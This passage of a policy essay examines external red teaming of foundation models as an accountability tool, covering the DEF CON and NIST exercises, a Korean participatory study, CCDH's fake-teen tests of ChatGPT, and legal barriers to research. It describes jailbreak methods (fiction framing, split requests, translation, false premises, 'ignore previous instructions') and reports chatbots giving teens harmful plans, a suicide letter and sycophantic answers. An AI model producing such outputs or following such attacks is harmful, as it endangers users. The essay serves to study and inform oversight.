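# External Red Teaming and the Accountability of Foundation Models: Laws, Proposals and Civic Initiatives

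## What accountability requires and what red teaming is

External red teaming is a deliberate attack on an AI system by people who do not work for its developer, to find out how the system fails or causes harm. These people may or may not have been invited. The usual target is a foundation model, a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses, from chatbots to software agents. European Union law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time, and each law sets its own threshold for what counts as one.

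Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union, California and Illinois have written some form of outside examination into law, and members of Congress have proposed more. People disagree about whether red teaming can satisfy such a demand or only gives useful material to others who can, partly because neither "red teaming" nor "accountability" has one settled meaning.

### One chatbot, four examinations

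*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Washington civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use "auditing", "red teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, so much so that the words risk losing their meaning. To see how they differ, suppose a company sells a general-purpose chatbot and has published a safety framework, a document naming the severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do about them. In it, the company promises that the chatbot will not help anyone make a chemical weapon and that it will test for this before every release.

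A red team would try to break the promise. Half a dozen chemists and people experienced at getting around chatbot safeguards might spend two weeks asking how to make a nerve agent. They might frame the request as a scene in a novel, split it into small, innocent-looking steps, or write it in Portuguese. They would then write a findings report listing the attacks that worked, with transcripts and an assessment of how serious each one is. If four attacks worked, the company would know of four weaknesses, but not how many more there are or how often an ordinary user would run into one.

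The term "evaluation" covers any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, including red teaming. Its most familiar form is a fixed set of questions. For example, a tester might send a chatbot 500 chemistry requests, grade every answer by the same rule and record the number of refusals, say 485, as the score. The tester can give next year's version the same test and compare the two scores, but neither score measures how the chatbot responds to requests outside the 500.

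An audit examines a company or a system against a stated standard, which here could be a law or the company's own framework. The auditor reads the test plans and release records, asks staff whether the tests came before the launch, and signs a conclusion, but may never use the chatbot. Bogen gives the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, under which auditors of the largest online platforms must choose between "positive," "positive with comments" and "negative." Verification is narrower. Someone takes one claim, such as "the chatbot refused 97 percent of these requests," reruns the test or checks the logs, and states whether the claim holds. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, treats verification as one form of audit. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) also reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations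 that use transparent criteria.

An auditor can hire a red team and use its findings as evidence, but the red team's report and the audit opinion cannot replace each other. The report has no pass mark, and a company can earn a clean audit opinion by faithfully following a weak framework.

Bogen points out that "red teaming" covers two different jobs. One is discovering harms that nobody has thought of, which requires a broad mix of testers with free rein. The other is checking whether a particular safeguard holds, which requires specialists and perhaps set definitions and a protocol for counting how often the safeguard fails. A company that cites the first kind of exercise as proof that its safeguards work is overstating what the exercise showed.

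### Bovens's account of accountability

Writers on AI have mostly taken their definition of accountability from a scholar of public administration at Utrecht who was writing about the European Union. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), called accountability "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against," and set out to make it narrow enough to check. In the narrow sense it is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. (Another paper, Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the sense in which people simply praise an organization for behaving well.)

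Giving an account has three stages. In the chatbot case, the company would first tell a regulator what it tested and why it decided to release the chatbot. The regulator would then ask why nobody tested the chatbot in Portuguese. Finally, the regulator would accept or reject the explanation, and a rejection might have consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Some hold that reporting, debate and judgment are enough. Bovens agreed with those who include possible sanctions in the definition, because without them the actor is only providing information, with no commitment. Yet he chose the softer word "consequences" to include informal ones, such as bad publicity, and to cover ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. The obligation to give an account can also be informal or even self-imposed,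 as in Bovens's example of a voluntary audit. A voluntary red-teaming scheme can therefore still meet the definition. A company that feels bound to answer for a red-team finding in front of television cameras is facing a kind of consequence.

Bovens argued that transparency does not amount to accountability, since it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. A company that posts its red-team results is transparent, but nobody in particular has to read them or can demand a reply. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that those who apply Bovens to algorithms share this view, holding that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, turns the definition into five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and holds that accountability exists only when all five are present.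 *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, and the public often has to go through the courts to have any influence.

None of these schemes has an obvious place for the red team, which is not the actor and is rarely the forum. The closest match in Bovens's article is the audit office, which can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament enforces them by putting pressure on the minister. On this reading, a red team's report contributes to accountability only if it reaches somebody with power over the company.

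### Five questions for any outside test

Five practical questions follow from the definition once a tester stands between the company and whoever judges it.

1. **Who chooses and pays the tester?** Bovens's forum is separate from the actor, and the separation weakens if the company that must explain itself also picks its examiner. Bogen's measure of independence is control: whether the developer decides which systems the testers see, what they may ask and how much of the findings comes out. Outside testers need not be there to check on anybody. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, lists among the uses of third-party assessors that they can add expertise and capacity to a developer's own testing.

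2. **What access does the tester get?** A forum has to be able to question the account it hears. NTIA describes a range from "black box" audits, which outsiders conduct without the company's help, to "white box" audits with substantial access to models and processes. With the public chatbot alone, a tester can catch the chatbot misbehaving but can hardly find out whether the company ran the tests it promised.

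3. **What standard applies?** Judgment needs a yardstick. Four successful attacks on the chatbot may be a good result or a terrible one, and Bogen recommends that evaluators define what would count as a concern before they run the test.

4. **Who sees the result?** This is Bovens's question of to whom the actor renders account. The answer may be the company alone, a regulator or everybody.

5. **What must follow from it?** The company might have to fix the flaw, delay a release, answer in public or pay a fine. Bovens asks only that consequences be possible, so an arrangement can pass without a guaranteed penalty. It fails if nothing could happen whatever the testers find.

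### From war games to the White House

Red teaming is much older than AI policy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, using teams that imitated attackers to assess the security of classified systems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units to challenge its own analysts' assumptions.

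Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI developers have adopted only a narrow version of red teaming. In their account, developers' testers look for flaws in a finished model, whereas red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone committed to it. The history is more mixed, since the NSA's teams also tested existing systems. This history explains why the term can lead people to expect either a break-in or a critical review of the whole project.

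According to the same paper, few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year it had appeared in a White House document, and the DEF CON hacker convention had hosted a mass public exercise. On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was to conduct "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems." Most of the seven already attacked their own models, but the agreement by all of them to let outside experts test their models before release was new, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*.

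The commitments answer some of the five questions. The companies would draw on "independent domain experts," but the text lets them choose the experts and does not mention what access the experts should get. Instead of a standard, it lists subjects: biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. It is firmer on publication, with a promise of public reports that would include the results of adversarial testing. It names no consequence for a bad result or a broken promise. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) noted the same day that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In July, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which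 excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Nine more companies signed later, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a job no official body had been given. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red teaming that covered every risk area on the list. A low score may reflect a lack of disclosure more than a lack of action, because the companies had promised public reporting under just one of the eight commitments. But if outsiders cannot tell whether a company acted without reporting it or did nothing, the commitment has not made that company accountable.

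### An order, a report and a revocation

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) officially defined AI red teaming in the US as organized testing to find weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* observed that this is broader than the usual meaning in security, because it does not strictly require anyone to play the attacker. The definition also does not require outsiders, so a company's own staff could do all of the testing.

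The order went further than the commitments in one respect, by requiring developers to report test results to the federal government. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose this duty on developers of "dual-use foundation models" under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defense. The term meant broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing serious security risks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. Developers had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards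 and Technology (NIST), which had 270 days to set up guidelines. Before that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

There was now a forum with legal power, and a standard was being developed. But the reporting provision required the developer only to describe the measures it had taken. It did not require an independent tester or provide for stopping a release after a bad result.

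NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), published in March 2024 after the agency read more than 1,400 public comments, describes accountability as a chain in which information feeds independent evaluations, and evaluations feed consequences such as liability and regulation. Red teaming, like auditing, is one of these evaluations. One chapter, *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), concludes that outside evaluations may be necessary for the riskiest systems. NTIA calls evaluations "accountability inputs" and treats the consequences that regulators, courts and markets impose as outputs. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had written more bluntly in its comment to NTIA that "assessments are themselves not a form of accountability." NTIA was more cautious than Bovens about consequences, writing only that accountability "may require" enforceable ones.

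The commenters disagreed about whether testing should be mandatory. Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI favored voluntary commitments on pre-deployment testing. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) lists the main objections as the lack of auditing standards and the expense, especially for small firms. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars; another group replied that this is small compared with the cost of developing a system. The cost objection looks weak for the few companies that train frontier models, but the lack of standards is harder to dismiss because auditors need agreed criteria to judge a system against. NTIA supported requiring independent evaluations of high-risk models and systems where needed, under existing powers or new ones.

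On January 20, 2025, the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Executive Order 14110, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it. The revocation removed the order's basis for compulsory reporting of red-team results. Wang and colleagues note that it did not undo the 2023 commitments. Under the terms of those commitments, the companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Calls for outside examination still grew. By September 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) was tracking state and federal bills, executive actions and proposals from the industry itself.

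## Public red teaming exercises since DEF CON 2023

### The Generative Red Team Challenge

Over two and a half days in August 2023, 2,244 people at the DEF CON convention in Las Vegas tried to make eight companies' language models misbehave. Three groups organized the event, called the Generative Red Team Challenge: AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that meets at DEF CON; SeedAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider access to AI; and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, the former head of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team.

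According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, a few developers were interested in the event before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but none were afterwards. Users were posting thousands of ChatGPT's failures online, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff saw the hackers as more of the same. By the end of January 2023, the organizers had decided to cancel the event. Austin Carson, SeedAI's founder, then revived the plan with a trial for 30 community-college students at the SXSW festival in March. White House staff liked it, and the companies agreed to take part if the organizers hid which company had made each model and disclosure waited until six months after the convention.

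Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, and the data company Scale AI built the testing platform. According to the organizers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), anyone at the convention could queue for one of 156 laptops and had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible. SeedAI also brought 220 students from 18 states, and Black Tech Street brought more than 60 residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa. The companies therefore did not choose the testers, but they helped design the challenges, working with the White House, civil-society groups and Humane Intelligence, which led the design.

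The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list all 21 tasks, which follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles. In one task, the participant had to extract a hidden credit card number from the model. In another, the model played a system administrator at a fictitious firm, and the participant had to talk it into handing over administrator rights. In others, participants had to get the model to produce wrong arithmetic, an invented mountain range, instructions for secret surveillance, or a harmful answer in another language that it would not give in English.

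Participants submitted conversations they thought had succeeded, and a panel of independent judges reviewed the accepted submissions and awarded points. The rules were fairly strict for some tasks (false political claims had to be checkable on Wikipedia) and looser for others. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July, one organizer could not grade several submissions because they lacked the right cultural background, and concluded that final grades needed more than one judge. The exercise set no standard for the models themselves, so no number of accepted failures counted as too many.

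The slides record 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions. Graders accepted 2,702 of the submissions, or 42 percent. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39 percent, which does not match these counts.

### What came out, and what companies had to do

The organizers published these totals within weeks, and the fuller report they had promised for February 2024 appeared that spring. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives the success rates: 76 percent of submissions for bad math, 61 percent for invented geography and 45 percent for legal misinformation. More than half of the attempts to get the credit card number or the administrator rights worked. Participants succeeded much less often in getting a model to excuse human rights violations (20 percent) or to call one group of people less valuable than another (24 percent). These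 rates are shares of the conversations that participants chose to submit, so they don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

The most useful finding was that asking a question with a false assumption worked much better than telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick that failed in all 580 tries. One participant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the model described Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, though Qatar is not a significant producer. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe. A professional team looking for ways around safeguards could easily miss such an ordinary failure.

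However, the report's executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), explains that the data carried no vendor labels, so readers could not tell which company's model had failed. It adds that the models were not equivalent anyway, since some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied complete systems with extra safety layers. Two of the companies tested, Google and Cohere, had staff among the report's authors, and all the partners received it in advance for review. The authors maintained that their analysis was independent.

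In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House that the organizers would give companies the data "so they can improve their LLMs." Neither that account nor the organizers' own mentions any duty to make repairs. Without vendor labels, there was also little informal pressure to make them, because a journalist could ask the industry about the false-premise problem but could not ask a particular company why its model had given out the card number.

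Mislove also wrote that the event had shown external red teaming to be an effective way to identify novel risks. Researchers from the institute Data & Society, who attended, disagreed. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) argued that challenges fixed in advance ruled out the discovery of "unknown unknowns." They are right about kinds of harm, because participants could not submit a kind outside the 21 set by the organizers. But participants could submit new methods of attack, since one challenge asked for a harmful response by any technique not on the organizers' handout. The researchers also reported that some participants did not think the exercise counted as red teaming. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, later called the event "misnamed" in the abstract of a 2024 talk, carried by the newsletter tl;dr sec, on the grounds that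 safety and bias testing involve no real adversary.

### The NIST exercise and its unpublished report

In 2024 NIST, the federal standards agency, became a partner in public red teaming while piloting a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) included a red-teaming level to identify a model's possible adverse outcomes and stress-test its safeguards. That August, Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported that NIST and Humane Intelligence were looking for volunteers for an online round, with a second round in person for those who did well.

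*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include the organizers, describes both rounds. Any adult living in the United States could enter the first, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in deliberately everyday settings: a meal planner that might give harmful food advice, a travel adviser that might make factual errors, and a film and television guide that was not supposed to reveal spoilers.

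The organizers chose the second-round team from the 30 highest scorers and brought it to the CAMLIS security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. Four companies had applied to have their products tested. The red teamers, in two groups, had to provoke failures in six categories of risk and judge whether NIST's risk framework for generative AI (AI 600-1) was useful for this work. The design was better than the one in Las Vegas in several respects. The testers had qualified by performance, the risk categories came from a public document, and the testers could criticize that document as well as the products.

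The report was never made public. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, the teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. They tested systems including Meta's Llama model, the AI modeling platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The testers also found some of the framework's categories too vague to use.

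Several unnamed people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive is unconfirmed. In July 2025 the new administration's AI action plan called for this kind of testing, while ordering NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its framework.

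Company representatives attended the Arlington event, so the developers may well have learned about their models' weaknesses, but outsiders cannot check whether they fixed them. Public sponsorship brought in qualified testers and a public standard, but it also gave officials the control over publication that the organizers had held at DEF CON. When Kennedy and colleagues presented the exercise at the same conference a year later, they still referred to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner," and their paper describes the design of the Arlington round but not its findings.

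### A model for other countries

The same paper proposes a general format, the cooperative public red-teaming exercise. A public body and a civil-society organizer recruit testers from across a country, and companies that build applications on other firms' models submit their products. The proposal responds to complaints that testing teams inside AI companies are too uniform and rely on the developer's own categories of harm, which may not be the ones users would name. It also addresses the complaint that general lists of risks are hard to apply in places with their own norms. The exercise would provide testing for small firms, which often cannot afford a red team and simply trust that the underlying model is safe.

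The proposal's third example, besides the two American rounds, comes from Singapore. In late 2024, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence ran a challenge, partly online, on multilingual and multicultural bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that it produced data for new benchmarks, which the Singaporean government is pursuing. Results are more likely to be used when a government wants them for its own purposes. But the proposed model includes no duty to publish and no consequence for companies that ignore the testers' findings, and both omissions look serious after the Arlington exercise.

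### Testers who are the targets

The organizers' case depends heavily on the idea that people with different life experiences notice different failures. A South Korean experiment tested what looking for those failures is like for such people. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Koreans call these schools by the derogatory term *jibangdae*, and their graduates face discrimination in hiring and even in dating.

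Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce harmful stereotypes about *jibangdae* graduates. Participants could use supplied prompt templates, and they judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Many drew on their own experience. One, who had worked as a private tutor, asked the model to play a parent in a competitive neighborhood who interviews a *jibangdae* tutor and then phones a friend to gossip about it. The model added insults about the tutor's shabby looks and lack of confidence.

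Participants also filled in psychological questionnaires before and after. Distress rose by an average of about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect, and negative emotions rose almost as much. Participants became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, although the overall drop in group esteem only just reached statistical significance. Their personal self-esteem did not measurably change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One participant said the insults hurt more coming from a machine trained on society's writing because "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me."

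One participant whose attacks all failed also felt ashamed of having tried so hard to make ChatGPT agree that *jibangdae* students were inferior. Most participants were still glad they had taken part, and 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. They described feeling proud of their skill and newly wary of AI.

The researchers had taken unusual care to protect participants. They screened out seven applicants at risk of renewed trauma, monitored participants for distress, offered a guided meditation afterwards and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. They recommend teaching testers beforehand how models come to produce biased text, and counting good answers from the model, as well as bad ones, as achievements. At DEF CON, the organizers avoided common triggers and kept a therapist on call. AI Village reports that nobody asked for help, but this is weak evidence that nobody needed it,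 since the organizers do not report measuring distress.

The study was small and had no control group or follow-up, so it cannot separate the effect of attacking one's own identity from the effect of reading abuse in general. It also had no comparison team of outsiders, so it shows that people can turn experience of discrimination into effective attacks, but not that they find more problems than others would. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, which supports at least the claim that group members judge harm differently.

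### Learning about AI without the power to change it

AI Village bases its argument for opening red teaming to everyone on computer security. *Generative Red Team 3*, its announcement of a third event, says that there are too many possible exploits for developers to account for them all, and that the security field has long dealt with this by letting anyone look for exploits and report them. Chowdhury argues that a public event captures a more diverse set of views than a typical professional team. The false-premise finding and the Howard organizer's trouble with grading provide decent support for both arguments.

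The educational case is probably stronger. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025), a Data & Society study based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, found that the events help people learn to live with these models and stay alert to their failures. The Korean exercise supports this finding, since several participants had relied on chatbots daily without ever thinking to attack one. People invited to test a model at an event can also attack it without breaking the company's terms of service, a protection that uninvited testers usually lack.

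But Singh and colleagues also see an imbalance of power, because the public can examine only finished systems and has no part in shaping them during development. They ask whether such exercises protect the public or use it. Software companies have relied on their users to find faults since the mid-2000s, when they began releasing products earlier and testing them less.

Friedler and colleagues argued in 2023 that finding vulnerabilities is not useful without a plan and resources to deal with them, and that these should be in place before the exercise starts. No participant in Las Vegas or Arlington could compel a fix. The objection is stronger for the Korean volunteers, one of whom hoped that such wounds would accumulate until AI became more ethical. Accepting them for that purpose makes sense only if a developer acts on the results.

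The organizers reply, in part, that repair was never the only aim. Their 2024 report presents public red teaming as a way for governments and civil society to gather evidence for better regulation, and the data as a benchmark that companies can test against. That is a fair defense of the exercise as research, but it leaves accountability to whoever uses the evidence. The Arlington report shows how easily evidence can fail to reach anyone who could use it.

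AI Village's more practical response was to change the format. It ran a second event at DEF CON in August 2024, which *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from the Georgetown University research center CSET, found less flashy and more procedural than the first. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers examined a single named model, OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). This time there was no list of 21 tasks. Under AI Village's *Rubric*, the test was whether a report showed a violation of the model card, the developer's own description of what a model is for and how it behaves.

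A panel from Ai2 and the Digital Safety Research Institute acted as the vendor and ruled on each report. AI Village's *GRT2 Vendor Walkthrough* explains that hackers received a cash bounty if their report led to a change in the model's documentation, and could appeal a refusal to the organizers. Findings here had a consequence, under rules everyone knew beforehand, but it was modest because a developer can document a flaw without fixing it. It also depended on Ai2's willingness to take part.

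## Testing without the company's invitation

Unlike participants in public exercises, campaign groups, journalists and academics often test chatbots without the developer's agreement. They use the same product as any customer, choose their own questions and decide what to publish, so neither a company nor a government partner can hold back the results. But the company has usually not promised to leave their accounts open or not to sue them.

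### Posing as 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested ChatGPT for its investigation *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one each for mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. They used a fixed list of 20 prompts per child to guide screen-recorded conversations of up to two hours. OpenAI's rules required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's consent if they were under 18, but CCDH found that ChatGPT neither verified ages nor recorded consent.

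CCDH also repeated its questions on a larger scale and graded 1,200 responses. According to Education Week (2025), CCDH classified 638 of them (53 percent) as harmful. In 47 percent of those cases, ChatGPT followed up with a message that encouraged more harmful behavior.

Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. Their story, published by PBS as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), reports that ChatGPT usually warned against the risky activity but then gave a detailed, personalized plan for it. ChatGPT also wrote a suicide letter addressed to a child's parents.

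Unlike the success rates from Las Vegas, the 53 percent figure counts every response. But CCDH's staff wrote the prompts to test the chatbot's safeguards, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary teenagers receive such answers. CCDH itself also decided what counted as harmful. The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT's alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues* quotes CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, as saying that "there are practically no guardrails." That overstates CCDH's results, since 562 of the responses were not classified as harmful.

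OpenAI responded on August 5, 2025, that it was continuing to improve the chatbot, and nothing obliged it to do more. But CCDH had named the product at fault, which the Las Vegas report did not do.

### The attorneys general's letter

Friedman (2025), in *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, reports that attorneys general from 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Character Technologies, on December 9, 2025. "Sycophantic" outputs flatter or agree with a user when they should not, and "delusional" outputs are false or feed a user's false beliefs.

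The attorneys general asked for safety tests before release and for recalls of products whose dangerous outputs a company could not stop. According to the business news site PYMNTS, they also asked companies to submit their models to independent safety audits that state and federal regulators can review, and to prevent accounts registered to children from receiving outputs that encourage drug use, self-harm or secrecy from parents. These demands overlap with CCDH's themes, but the overlap does not prove that its investigation prompted the letter.

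The news site Storyboard18 adds that the auditors could be academics or civil-society groups, and that they should be able to evaluate systems before release without needing the company's prior approval. Groups like CCDH could then examine a chatbot before teenagers used it, and regulators could review the audits.

The letter was only a request for these rights, but it had some force because attorneys general can sue. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the attorneys general cited child-protection statutes that the companies might be violating. They also asked each company to make named executives responsible. The standard is the letter's weakest part because, although "sycophantic and delusional" describes a real problem, an auditor would also need to know how many such answers a model may give, and to which questions,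 before it fails.

### Terms of service and account bans

People who test a chatbot uninvited have usually accepted terms of service that forbid the test. These terms include usage policies, which ban such things as getting the model to produce hate speech or bypassing its safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven companies and found that terms meant to stop malicious users also restrict good-faith research. A company can take the researcher to court or close their account, often without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.

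The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the cases known to its 23 authors, Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, had found that the generator had a "visual plagiarism problem," and the company repeatedly suspended the account used for the work without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. Opening a new account is also difficult, because Midjourney bans the user's credit card and email address too.

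Account closures also affect researchers who keep their accounts. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who study text because images seem riskier, who wait to see what happens to others, or who share findings only with close contacts. Much of the research also concentrates on models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Researchers can attack a downloaded model on their own computers, without an account that a company could close. They therefore choose what to test partly by what is safe for them, and a closed model with a hundred million users may get less scrutiny than it should.

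It is hard to say how much research the terms prevent. The authors relied largely on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out researchers who were deterred altogether, and they report that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. At a workshop in October 2024, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, said that real examples of deterred research would be very helpful in making the case for reform. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes the workshop.

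### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. It allows criminal charges and private lawsuits. Whether it covers a cleverly worded prompt is a complicated legal question, but companies have shown some interest in arguing that it does. Longpre and colleagues point out that when OpenAI tried to get the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against it dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

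In 2022 the US Justice Department announced a policy that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under this law. The policy defines such research as work to find or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability." A chatbot that helps a child hide an eating disorder has a serious flaw, but it is hard to call that a security flaw. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside hackers, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing, because it applies only to prosecutors.

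State lawmakers have not filled a related gap in legal protection for people who use AI models to find flaws in other systems. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for hackers, reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills regulate developers, and none contains a safe harbor (a rule protecting good-faith researchers from legal action) for AI-assisted security research.

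### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Another US law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids people to get around the technical locks on copyrighted works. Congress wrote it with piracy in mind, but it also covers locks on software, which is protected by copyright. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, and there is already one for good-faith security research.

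In 2023 a petitioner requested a DMCA exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Academics, HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council then sought to widen it to "trustworthiness" research, including research into discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful outputs. Two organizations representing the DVD and Blu-ray copy-protection systems objected that such purposes were "effectively without any limit at all." Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the Commerce Department's NTIA supported an exemption for AI research.

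In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the proposed exemption for two reasons. First, the obstacles that researchers described, such as account rules and usage limits, come from companies' control over their own online services, which a copyright exemption would not change. Second, she thought the research was unlikely to break section 1201. It was unclear whether someone typing prompts into a chatbot gains access to the model itself, or whether copyright protects the model. If the research did fall under section 1201, she wrote, all four factors that courts use to decide whether a use is fair would favor the researchers.

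The Librarian accepted her recommendations in full on October 25, 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson, an official at the office, said the refusal was not a judgment on the research. It was "simply not within the scope of 1201," as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes her.

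Researchers did not get the exemption, but they received an official opinion that they probably do not need one. The opinion is useful, but a court could disagree with it, and it does not help researchers whose accounts a company has closed. The Register left that problem to lawmakers and other agencies. Supporters of an exemption can bring better evidence to the next round, due in 2027.

### Images that are illegal to make

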